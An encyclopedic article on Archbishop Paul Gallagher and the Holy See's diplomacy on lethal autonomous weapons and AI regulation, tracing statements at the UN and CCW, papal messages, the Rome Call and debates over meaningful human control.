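# Archbishop Paul Gallagher and the Holy See's diplomacy on AI and autonomous weapons

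## Gallagher's office and the Holy See's position on weapons before 2023

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher has been the Holy See's Secretary for Relations with States, in effect its foreign minister, since November 2014. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, with its own standing in international law, and conducts diplomacy in the pope's name. The causes Gallagher has taken to the United Nations include the control of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He is best known on this subject for asking the General Assembly in 2023 for a moratorium. By then, other Vatican diplomats had been arguing against such weapons for ten years in the Geneva talks that led to a decision by governments in November 2026.

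Gallagher comes from Liverpool, where Archbishop Derek Worlock ordained him in 1977. He earned a doctorate in canon law in Rome and entered the papal diplomatic service in 1984, with early postings in Tanzania, Uruguay and the Philippines. From 2000 he represented the Holy See at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. Pope John Paul II made him nuncio, or papal ambassador, to Burundi in 2004, and attackers bombed his residence there in 2008. He moved to Guatemala in 2009 and Australia in 2012, and Pope Francis called him back to Rome in 2014. None of these postings was devoted to arms control.

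Gallagher's office is a section of the Secretariat of State, the department that runs the Holy See's political business. It deals with governments, negotiates agreements on the Church's legal position in particular countries, and manages the Holy See's presence in international organisations. Gallagher reports to the Cardinal Secretary of State, Pietro Parolin, who reports to the pope, but he has some room for initiative. In 2022 an interviewer asked him whether the pope had authorised him to describe Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. Gallagher replied that he had spoken in the name of the Holy See, and that "the Holy Father hasn't corrected me so far".

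### Who speaks for the Holy See

The pope, Parolin, Gallagher, or one of the nuncios in New York and Geneva may speak for the Holy See at the UN. The New York nuncio covers the General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament. Caccia spoke there as nuncio in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2021). The Geneva nuncio covers the talks on autonomous weapons. Silvano Tomasi held that post when the talks began, and Ivan Jurkovič followed him. Ettore Balestrero has held it since 2023, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024).

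News reports often confuse Gallagher with Parolin. In the Associated Press story *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for lethal autonomous weapons*, Peltz (2023) called Gallagher "the Vatican's top diplomat", and the photo caption gave him the title of Secretary of State, which belongs to Parolin. Journalists use "top diplomat" for Parolin too. Many headlines name only "the Vatican", so a report that "the Vatican" wants a ban is not evidence that Gallagher asked for one.

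All of them speak for a permanent observer. The Holy See is not one of the General Assembly's 193 member states (Arocho Esteves, 2021, *World leaders must to do more to help the vulnerable*). It can take part in debates but cannot vote. This matters less for weapons treaties, because the Holy See can sign and ratify them like any state. It is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, and can submit its own proposals there.

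### What an autonomous weapon is

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. In one version, an operator watches the video feed, picks out a vehicle and orders the strike. In another, the operator marks a zone on a map and launches the drone, whose software compares the camera image with stored patterns of military vehicles and steers the drone into the first match. The second version fits the description that Human Rights Watch (2021) and most diplomats use, of a weapon that selects and attacks its target with no human intervention. The operator chooses the zone and the time of launch, but no one chooses the specific vehicle or checks who is standing next to it.

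Other systems are harder to classify, and states have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. The UN's regional information centre, UNRIC (2025), lists air defences that detect, track and intercept threats on their own, and uncrewed craft whose software guides the final approach during electronic interference. A broad definition would include both.

Much of the argument has therefore shifted from the machine to the person using it. "Meaningful human control" requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of lethal force. How much control this demands is disputed, since even an operator with four seconds to approve a target proposed by software is formally in control. Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, had already set a higher standard when discussing ordinary remotely piloted drones. He said the people making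 the decision need training, good information and enough time to make a sound ethical judgment. Governments have been vaguer. The 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) calls for "appropriate" control, judgement and involvement, and acknowledges that states may understand those words differently.

### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has handled the issue since 2017, and any party to the convention may attend, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

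The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch described the review conference of December 2021 as a choice between a mandate to negotiate a protocol and a move to another forum. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, a handful of states blocked the mandate. The conference did not move the talks elsewhere either, and settled on ten more days of discussion in 2022. Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* (2021) notes that the experts were told to develop any measures by consensus. They held the ten days of discussion in two sessions, in March and July, according to the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

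That October the 70 states, including the United States, Britain and France, conceded that it had been hard to turn the discussions into concrete outcomes. But they described some convergence on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and regulating the rest. Russia, China, India, Israel and the Holy See did not join the statement. The Holy See's observer status cannot be the reason, since the State of Palestine, also an observer, did join.

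A serious argument for consensus is that rules on a weapon are most useful when the countries that build it accept them, and a vote cannot make them do so. In 2017, for example, 122 states voted to adopt the nuclear ban treaty, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

Holy See officials have given mixed signals on whether negotiations should require consensus. In February 2021 Gallagher told the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that decides by consensus and had been deadlocked for two decades, that certain issues "should rise above consensus" (Holy See Mission, *High-Level Segment of the 2021 Session of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2021). Seven months later Parolin asked the General Assembly to safeguard the principle of consensus in negotiations (Holy See Mission, *Cardinal Pietro Parolin Addresses the United Nations General Assembly*, 2021). The two remarks can be reconciled,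 since Parolin was worried that UN bodies were narrowing to a few disputed issues, but they do not establish a clear view on whether a weapons treaty should go ahead over objections.

The kind of agreement a speaker asks for also matters. A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a new protocol to the CCW, that creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. A political declaration, such as the joint statement of October 2022, is not legally binding, so a government that ignores it risks only its reputation. A moratorium is an agreed halt while states negotiate permanent rules. It can be set by a treaty or a public promise, and a government can support one before deciding what the permanent rules should be.

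### The nuclear precedent

The Holy See had a developed position on nuclear weapons before it addressed autonomous ones. In 1982 John Paul II told the UN that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The Holy See ended that tolerance under Francis. Gallagher signed and ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons for the Holy See on 20 September 2017. The Holy See Mission's *High Level Week* (2017) describes the event as making history. In November of that year, Francis condemned the very possession of nuclear weapons.

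Gallagher has often defended this position. In *Focusing on People*, his speech to the General Assembly five days after the signing, Gallagher (2017) presented the ban as a contribution to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties have promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. A year later he said that the Holy See would continue to oppose both possession and use, according to Independent Catholic News' *Archbishop Gallagher*. In September 2021 he blamed deterrence for driving the arms race and feeding mistrust, and asked governments to redirect money from military spending to a global fund against hunger (Holy See Mission, *General Assembly High-Level Plenary Meeting*, 2021).

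He has been more cautious about pressing the matter inside the Church. The National Catholic Reporter's *Vatican's foreign minister reaffirms church's shift away from accepting nuclear deterrence* (2021) quotes him as preferring to leave initiatives to local bishops' conferences because so much depends on their governments' policies.

Because of the Holy See's nuclear doctrine, Vatican diplomats were used to asking for treaties even when the states with the weapons would not join. The doctrine was less useful on timing, because the ban on nuclear weapons came 72 years after their first use, while the debate in Geneva was about stopping autonomous weapons before armies had them.

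### What the nuncios argued in Geneva

Tomasi set out the case in full on 13 May 2014, at the first CCW experts' meeting on the subject. In the text, carried in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he asked whether well-programmed machines that make battlefield decisions in compliance with humanitarian law could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. He answered no. Some researchers had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would hold a weapon to the rules on sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm. Tomasi replied that this would be insufficient even if it worked, because killing would still happen without a person's moral reasoning or compassion. This concerned him more than the risk that machines would make mistakes. He pointed to studies of soldiers, who are averse to taking life and sometimes hold back because of it.

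Tomasi also argued on practical grounds that if a machine commits what would be a war crime, it becomes impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. He added that a government that risks none of its own soldiers faces fewer political consequences at home for going to war, and so has one less reason for restraint. In response to the claim that someone else will build these weapons anyway, he said that only larger states were likely to develop complex systems. But he thought others would copy them without much difficulty, so the inventor would gain only a temporary advantage and the weapons would spread permanently. As a model for a response, he cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which he said dealt with a technology before it spread.

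Better sensors and software could weaken the arguments about errors, but the objection to delegating the decision at all would apply even to a machine that made none. That objection will not persuade anyone who judges weapons by how many civilians they kill. The Geneva mission used both kinds of argument. On 3 August 2021 it warned the expert group about swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones over cities, as Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021) reported. Its concerns there were technical. In passages quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021), it said that a system trained on limited data may pick up a hidden bias and misidentify its targets, and that the random behaviour of a swarm makes indiscriminate harm more likely.

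The Holy See asked for more as the decade went on. In November 2013, Tomasi supported only a mandate to start discussing the subject. By April 2015, he thought it wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control, according to Vatican Radio (2015). Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that Jurkovič called prompt action an imperative duty in a November 2018 speech. The following March, he asked how such weapons could comply with "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", as McIntyre reported for Catholic News Service. The phrase comes from an old clause in the law of war for cases that treaties do not cover.

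For the review conference of December 2021, the Holy See submitted a working paper on turning ethical concerns into rules, which the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists among the conference documents. The Holy See also expressed disappointment at the minimal progress towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Zengarini (2021) in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*.

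In autumn 2022 the Holy See's delegation urged the First Committee to consider a moratorium. The Holy See Mission's *Statement of the Holy See at the General Debate* records the proposal, which came a year before Gallagher brought it to the General Assembly. The delegation argued that autonomous weapons cannot comply with humanitarian law because they separate the human capacity for moral judgment from acts that injure or kill. This goes further than the joint statement that 70 states made the same month. If no autonomous weapon can comply, there are none left to regulate, as those states wanted, and all of them would fall under the prohibition.

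### Gallagher's own speeches

Gallagher had little part in the Holy See's diplomacy on AI and autonomous weapons before 2023. His 2017 speech to the General Assembly covers nuclear weapons, small arms and the arms trade, but not AI or autonomous weapons. *Making the United Nations Relevant to All People* (Gallagher, 2018) doesn't mention them either, although it lists the weapons treaties to which the Holy See was committed, including those on cluster munitions and landmines. Judging by the summaries in the Holy See Mission's *Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher at the 73rd Session of the General Assembly* (2018), none of the nine shorter statements from that session concerned AI. His September 2021 speech on nuclear weapons also doesn't mention AI or autonomous weapons.

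The exception is Gallagher's address to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2021. He said that disarmament applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and "just as strongly" to military competition in outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence. He mentioned autonomous weapons in a parenthesis, as an example of military competition in artificial intelligence. He added that states' common responsibilities in these fields set concrete limits, but he did not specify the limits or call for a treaty or moratorium on autonomous weapons. His two formal proposals that day were an expert study of verification and a return to talks on general disarmament. The Holy See Mission's summary, *Archbishop Paul Gallagher Addresses the 2021 Session of the Conference on Disarmament* (2021), quotes the sentence without the parenthesis on autonomous weapons.

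Gallagher speaks at the UN many times a year and may have made another passing mention of the subject in this period, but the prominent statements came from others. Pope Francis warned the General Assembly in 2020 that autonomous weapons would irreversibly change warfare by detaching it further from human agency. In November 2021, Parolin addressed UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, on civilian AI and called for strict worldwide criteria for developing the technology, according to Rome Call's *AI Ethics at UNESCO* (2022).

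## The 2023 call for a moratorium and Pope Francis's messages on AI

On 26 September 2023 Gallagher raised AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly's annual general debate. He gave it only a few paragraphs, and most of the speech concerned other subjects, including distrust between governments, nuclear weapons, religious freedom and the war in Ukraine. Peltz still ranked his remarks among the most extensive on AI at the assembly, although Britain devoted most of its speech to the subject.

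### From daily life to weapons

*Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (Gallagher, 2023) opens its passage on AI by quoting Pope Francis on how software changes human action in general. Many acts now combine a person's input with an automatic calculation, which makes it harder to foresee their effects or work out how much each part contributed. For example, a loan officer may turn down an applicant because of a computed score without knowing what produced it, while the programmer has never heard of the applicant. Gallagher concludes that there is an urgent need for "serious ethical reflection" on building such systems into daily life.

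Gallagher then warned against discriminatory uses of AI that harm "the most fragile and excluded", and quoted Francis again as saying that no one should entrust a decision about a person's life and future to an algorithm. Gallagher said this holds in all situations, including the development and use of LAWS. He therefore based his case against the weapons on a rule that also applies to civilian software. Anyone who thinks a person should decide a parole request has a stronger reason to want a person to decide whom to kill, because someone who has been killed cannot appeal the decision.

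He asked states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument "governing LAWS" and to observe a moratorium until the negotiations ended. He also called it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems.

Gallagher said only that the use of autonomous weapons should be in line with international humanitarian law, whereas the Holy See's delegation had argued a year earlier that such weapons cannot comply with it. A treaty "governing" the weapons could ban all of them or permit some under conditions.

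He also did not specify whether the moratorium would cover development as well as use, where the negotiations should take place, or when they should finish. Nor did he call it "immediate", a word Holy See diplomats added later. Because the pause would last as long as the talks, a government that wanted these weapons would have to consider that talks run by consensus might never end, while a government that opposed the weapons would have little reason to hurry. A fixed term with a review would have eased that problem.

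Gallagher justified human oversight by saying that "only human beings are truly capable" of judging the ethical impact of their actions and the responsibilities that follow. If he is right, a machine can never be morally responsible for a killing. It is less clear what this requires of the people who use one. The operator of a loitering munition who chooses only the zone still makes an ethical judgment, but not about the person who dies there. The word "consistent" may mean that judgment must continue throughout the attack, but Gallagher did not explain it.

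Peltz's story led with the moratorium. The Holy See's own news service did not mention it. Tulloch's *Archbishop Gallagher to UN* covered the need for human oversight but left out both the moratorium and the proposed treaty. The United Nations summary of the speech also leaves out both, but it includes Gallagher's support for an international AI organisation.

### An international organisation for AI

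Gallagher said this organisation would help countries exchange scientific and technological information as fully as possible for peaceful uses, and promote the common good and human development. The wording resembles Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states that have given up biological weapons promise each other the fullest possible exchange of knowledge for peaceful purposes, so that they don't lose access to the science.

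An AI organisation on this model would mainly benefit countries with little AI research of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work for nuclear technology, but it also sends inspectors to check that civilian material is not going into bombs. Gallagher mentioned no inspectors, licences or safety standards, so the organisation he described could not have policed the moratorium he had just requested.

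The idea also fits poorly with the rest of his speech. He had said earlier that UN reform should not start with more "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions", and that the UN should restore the distinction between the actions of states and those of civil society. Yet he wanted a new institution and a "whole of society approach" for AI. He may have thought AI was new enough to justify an exception, but he did not make that argument.

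The UN was about to take a more modest step by convening an expert advisory board on AI. Peltz expected the board to examine the science, the risks and opportunities, and governments' approaches, but such a board can only advise governments. Secretary-General António Guterres had also urged states to agree by 2026 on a legally binding ban on weapons systems that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. Gallagher did not mention the 2026 deadline. The Holy See mission in New York later told a UN meeting that it "strongly welcomes" the Secretary-General's recommendation.

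### Francis asks for a treaty on AI

On 14 December 2023, eleven weeks after Gallagher's speech, the Vatican published the pope's message for the World Day of Peace, which the Church marks on 1 January (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *World Day of Peace 2024*, 2023). In the message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) asked states to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms", whereas Gallagher had asked for binding rules only on weapons.

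Francis argued that because AI operates worldwide, governments need international agreements as well as their own laws. He wanted public bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people affected, and thought it was not enough to presume that developers would act ethically. He gave examples that Gallagher had not, such as software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum. A biased system can repeat the same error in every case, whereas a biased official can harm only the people whose cases he handles. Francis also warned that the criteria behind a decision may become obscure, which lets producers escape responsibility for it.

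Francis did not say what duties the treaty should impose or who should enforce them. He noted in the same message that science has no single definition of AI. The drafters of a treaty on all forms of AI would therefore have to define it or regulate particular uses instead.

Francis asked for less on weapons than Gallagher had. He called research on LAWS a cause for "grave ethical concern", but proposed neither a moratorium nor a separate treaty on them. He repeated word for word Gallagher's demand for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight", which suggests a shared draft or a common source but does not show who wrote the phrase. Francis added his own concerns that remote-controlled weapons had already dulled people's sense of the devastation they cause, and that sophisticated weapons could end up with terrorists.

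*Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Francis, 2024), the pope's message for World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2024, is mostly about journalism and disinformation and does not mention autonomous weapons. Francis wrote that he had been the subject of deepfakes, which are convincing but false images or recordings. He repeated the request for a treaty, adding that regulation alone is "not sufficient" because people also need wisdom in using the technology.

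### The G7 address

On 14 June 2024 Francis spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address a G7 summit, according to White (2024). He read only part of the speech aloud because of time limits, but the whole text went into the official record, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB).

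In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) distinguishes between choosing and deciding, which is the main addition to Gallagher's argument. He says that a machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics. A person can also decide, which means weighing the values and duties at stake as well as the likely outcome. An autonomous weapon that matches a vehicle to a stored pattern has made a choice in this sense, but no one has thereby considered whether the people in the vehicle ought to die.

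Francis illustrated the difference with a civilian case. Some courts use software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend if allowed to serve a sentence at home. The program may draw on the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, so prejudice in those categories can affect the result. Even an unpaid parking fine from years ago may count. Francis objected that people change and can surprise others by their actions, and that a machine cannot take this into account. His example made Gallagher's brief warning about discrimination somewhat more concrete.

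Francis then told the leaders that it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". This was firmer than Gallagher's request for a treaty "governing" them, because it specified a ban. But Francis asked for less in the short term, because he wanted the process to begin with more human control and did not ask for a moratorium before the ban.

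Francis summed up his position as "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Taken literally, this rule bars machines from choosing to kill people but does not otherwise limit what they do by themselves. A ship's defences could shoot down an incoming missile without human approval, but could not choose on their own to attack a crewed aircraft.

### The 2024 expert talks in Geneva

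Balestrero, the nuncio in Geneva, brought the pope's texts to the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, which met in March and August 2024. The Holy See's *Le Saint-Siège et les Organisations internationales*, a record of its 2024 delegations, lists him first at both sessions and does not list Gallagher at either.

His March statement relied on the World Day of Peace message. Merlo's *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot think, feel, decide or answer for what they do. He urged the experts to prioritize discussing the prohibition and regulation of autonomous weapons.

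In August, Balestrero (2024) opened *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* with the pope's G7 call for an eventual ban. He said the Holy See wanted the talks to produce "a solid legally binding instrument" and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on both development and use. Gallagher had left unclear whether the moratorium covered both. Since Francis had not asked for a moratorium at the G7, this part of the position came from the diplomats.

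Balestrero drew on the distinction between choosing and deciding when he commented on the "rolling text", a draft the chair revised as the talks went on. He welcomed its references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement", but wanted states to agree on what these terms meant. The distinction helps explain why, since an operator can control a weapon without exercising any judgment about its target.

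Balestrero also supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with humanitarian law and to write prohibitions and restrictions accordingly. This was closer to the approach of the 70 states than to the delegation's 2022 claim that no autonomous weapon could comply. The change made the Holy See's position easier to negotiate over, though he still wanted ethical considerations to count alongside the law.

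One of Balestrero's footnotes shows that the pope and the diplomats influenced each other. He cited the Holy See's working paper of December 2021 for the claim that no set of algorithms can replicate human moral judgment. Francis had made nearly the same point in the World Day of Peace message, giving his authority to an argument that Vatican diplomats had already used in Geneva.

Balestrero also cited a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing public conscience, the law-of-war standard that Jurkovič had invoked in 2019. But a conference about regulating these weapons is weak evidence of public opinion because it mostly attracts people who already care about the issue.

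In New York, the Holy See mission used the pope's message at the UN Disarmament Commission. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* objects to autonomous weapons "that lack the appropriate human control". Like Balestrero's August statement, this wording does not rule out systems with enough human control.

### The Rome Call

Gallagher took his 2023 warnings about discrimination and algorithms from an address Francis gave that January to a meeting on the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute for ethical questions in science and medicine, launched the Call, a voluntary statement, on 28 February 2020. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2021) lists Microsoft, IBM and itself as the first co-signatories. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) also lists David Sassoli, then president of the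 European Parliament.

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must take everyone's needs into account.
- Responsibility: the people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must work dependably.
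- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

The Rome Call website now lists "accountability" in place of "responsibility", with the explanation that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Gallagher makes a similar argument about weapons, but the 2020 text does not mention them.

Cisco, the networking company, joined the signatories in April 2024, and Catholic News Agency reported that Cisco's chief executive supported the principles. That July, leaders of several religions signed in Hiroshima at a meeting called AI Ethics for Peace. The location linked the event to the dangers of military technology, but the six principles they endorsed were unchanged.

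Kahn predicted when the Call appeared that critics would find it vague, impractical and hard to enforce. The Call does not specify, for example, whether a system must be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affects. Some of the most effective systems are very hard for anyone to interpret, and some researchers feared that a strict explainability rule would delay useful medical applications. Kahn also noted that Microsoft had recently won a large cloud-computing contract with the Pentagon, which has since cancelled it. The work could have included support for targeted killings by drone. Kahn doubted that this would fit the Vatican's principles, and the Call set up no body to rule on such conflicts.

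Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that signing showed seriousness of purpose, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). IBM's John Kelly said his company did not hand its technology to just anyone who would pay. Francis gave a more general defence at the G7, arguing that people who cannot agree on a single set of values may still find shared principles for resolving particular dilemmas.

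These replies answer the charge of insincerity better than the charge of weakness. A signature gives employees and journalists a public standard to hold a company to, but it does not show whether the company is keeping its promise. The Call was not meant to replace law, and it asked for new regulation of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. Francis had written that no one should simply presume developers will act well, which is part of the case for the treaty he proposed.

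Neither the text of the Call nor Kahn's account of its launch mentions Gallagher. His only documented connection with it is that he quoted it in his 2023 speech.

### The Global Digital Compact

Gallagher referred to the Global Digital Compact once in the same speech, while governments were still negotiating it. He wanted everyone involved in developing new technologies to take part in the discussion. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation.

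In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments promise to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on governing it. They also commit to human oversight of AI and to partnerships that would give developing countries better access to models, data, training and computing power. These partnerships resemble the exchange of knowledge that Gallagher wanted from an international organisation. But the governments neither created such an organisation nor agreed to negotiate the AI treaty that Francis had requested. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, sees "significant structural hurdles" to carrying out the compact.

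The Compact applies only to "the non-military domain". The Pact deals with autonomous weapons separately and leaves them to the talks in Geneva. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the draft rules for the panel and the dialogue, repeats the restriction. Under those rules, the panel could study how well software recognises people in photographs, but not whether a weapon using similar software can tell a soldier from a civilian. Gallagher had discussed daily life, weapons and international cooperation as parts of one problem, while the UN was assigning civilian and military AI to different bodies.

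Parolin spoke for the Holy See at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, the day after the Pact was adopted. In the text published by the Holy See (2024), he said AI urgently needed regulation and called for a framework covering its whole lifecycle, including data protection, accountability, bias and effects on employment. He also called for general disarmament and the elimination of nuclear weapons, but did not mention autonomous weapons. His formal reservations about the Pact and its annexes concerned reproductive health and gender, not AI.

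Gallagher was not in the delegation to the summit, according to the official list, and did not speak there on the finished Compact.

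## The 2025 speeches and the case against autonomous weapons

Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him in May, but the Holy See's position on autonomous weapons did not visibly change. Gallagher spoke about AI at four UN meetings that year, one before the succession and three after. He is known to have asked for new rules on LAWS at only one of them, the Security Council's debate on AI.

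### Four speeches

Gallagher's speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 26 February was mostly about nuclear weapons and the Conference's long deadlock. Castellano Lubov (2025), reporting for Vatican News, quotes him as calling LAWS "a cause for grave ethical concern". Her report mentions no call for a moratorium or treaty on them.

Gallagher was more specific at the Security Council on 25 September. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), he supported "an immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS" and a legally binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control. In his 2023 speech he had left open whether the moratorium would cover development. Now he said it would, in much the same terms as Balestrero had used in Geneva, but he still named no forum or deadline. On 22 May, the Holy See (2025) had backed a treaty "prohibiting" LAWS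 by 2026, whereas the instrument Gallagher supported would allow weapons that leave people in control.

The next day he addressed a meeting on eliminating nuclear weapons. His speech includes one sentence on AI, which warns of a new arms race that extends to space assets and missile defence (Holy See, 2025). The September newsletter of the Holy See's mission in New York (Holy See, 2025) quotes him as saying "Now is the time to act decisively", but the published speech does not contain those words.

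On 29 September Gallagher spoke in the General Debate, where he had first asked for the moratorium two years earlier. He did not repeat the request, though he had made it to the Security Council four days before. In the text from the Holy See (2025), the discussion of AI comes between those of migration and workers' rights, and the passage on disarmament does not mention AI. Gallagher said that AI "makes choices autonomously", with results its programmers did not foresee, and that it must never replace human moral judgment. He asked for ethical guidelines and regulation, and warned that many workers could lose their jobs.

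The omission does not show that he had changed his mind. The speech covers dozens of subjects, from debt relief to scam centres in Southeast Asia, and he had just raised LAWS in a more specialised debate. But a minister who heard only this speech would not have learned that the Holy See wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

| Speech in 2025 | Requests on AI and autonomous weapons | Requests on nuclear weapons and military spending |
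|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament, 26 February | None in the Vatican News report | Serious talks on eliminating stockpiles; a global fund against hunger |
| Security Council, 25 September | Immediate moratorium on LAWS; a binding treaty securing human control | None |
| Nuclear disarmament meeting, 26 September | None | Wider membership of the nuclear treaties; a test ban in force; talks on fissile material |
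| General Debate, 29 September | Ethical guidelines and regulation for AI in general | Smaller stockpiles; no modernisation; a global fund paid for from military budgets |

### Machines and moral judgment

Gallagher gave the Security Council his reasoning in two sentences. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Machines lack moral judgment.
2. Decisions over life and death require moral judgment.
3. People must therefore make those decisions.

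For the claim about machines, he cited paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January with Francis's approval. That paragraph takes its wording from Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. Diplomats had already made the claim in Geneva, and they could now cite a doctrinal text for it. Leo XIV has since restated it, writing that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", as the USCCB quotes him.

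According to a footnote in *Antiqua et nova*, even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", meaning that it would perform the tasks of a mind without having one. Better technology therefore cannot refute the document's argument, but many governments do not share the view of human nature behind it. They could accept a weaker claim that is enough for a treaty: no existing weapon understands what it means to kill someone or can be held responsible for doing so.

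A machine's lack of moral judgment matters only when it takes over a task that needs such judgment, which is why nobody considers it a reason to ban rifles. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that killing is one of those tasks. One defense of this claim is that people who exercise moral judgment make better decisions, for instance by holding fire when a lawful target turns out to be a frightened teenager. Evidence could count against that defense. The other, close to what Tomasi argued in 2014, is that it wrongs people to kill them without anyone having considered whether they should die, however accurate the weapon.

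### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator watching a drone's video feed sees an armoured vehicle parked beside a farmhouse. She checks that nobody is near it and orders an attack. Jamming cuts the radio link twenty seconds before impact. Software that then takes over can improve accuracy, as UNRIC notes, but it moves critical judgments away from the operator. The drone's next action depends on how its designers and commanders set it up before launch.

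The drone could break off and come down in an empty field. That keeps people in control, but an enemy with a good jammer could stop every drone of this type. It could instead carry on towards the same vehicle. The operator has judged that attack, but she can no longer stop it if a child walks out of the farmhouse. Or, if the vehicle has driven away, the drone could search for another one that matches its stored pattern, in which case nobody would have judged the attack that takes place.

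*Antiqua et nova* and Gallagher's speeches give no test for telling these cases apart. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, includes a more practical list of requirements by the legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock. They say the people in charge must understand how the system behaves in its surroundings, be able to monitor its reliability, define its targets and restrictions in advance, and judge whether the use of force is legal.

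The drone's operator therefore has to know that it will continue the attack without her if the link drops, and how often it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Her commander has to set the target, a boundary and a time limit, and the software has to abandon the attack if it loses sight of the vehicle. Under those conditions, twenty seconds without a link is arguably compatible with meaningful human control, because what she saw at the farmhouse is probably still true. Ten minutes is too long, since a family could have come home. Even a five-second search for a new target is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless someone has already established that everything the drone might find in the search area is a lawful target and that no civilians are nearby.

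*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum, and this drone moves along it in flight, from control by a person at launch to control by software at impact. A treaty that only listed forbidden models would not account for this, because the same model can behave in any of the three ways depending on its settings. Gallagher's wording works better because he asks for human control over decisions rather than a ban on a type of machine. But treaty drafters would still have to settle how long a decision remains valid once the person who made it has lost contact with the weapon.

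### Frightened soldiers and fearless machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear death, so it does not need to shoot first when unsure who is approaching. *Warfare* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that machines may be more transparent about what they did. It cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the moral conclusion some people draw, that restricting autonomous weapons is hard to justify if they would kill fewer innocents.

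Those figures show that soldiers protect each other, not that software can tell a farmer carrying a spade from a fighter carrying a rifle. Armies could also get the transparency by recording what human-controlled weapons do. UNRIC quotes a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that an AI system may respond unpredictably to a situation missing from its training data. Wars produce many such situations, some of which the enemy creates to confuse the software.

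Balestrero has directly answered the claim that autonomous weapons could save civilians. Periódico Avenida, a Spanish-language outlet, quotes him as saying that increasingly sophisticated weapons, even ones meant to reduce collateral damage, are not a lasting solution because war begins in the human heart. This is a weak reply, because a weapon that spared more civilians would be worth having even if it did nothing to end war.

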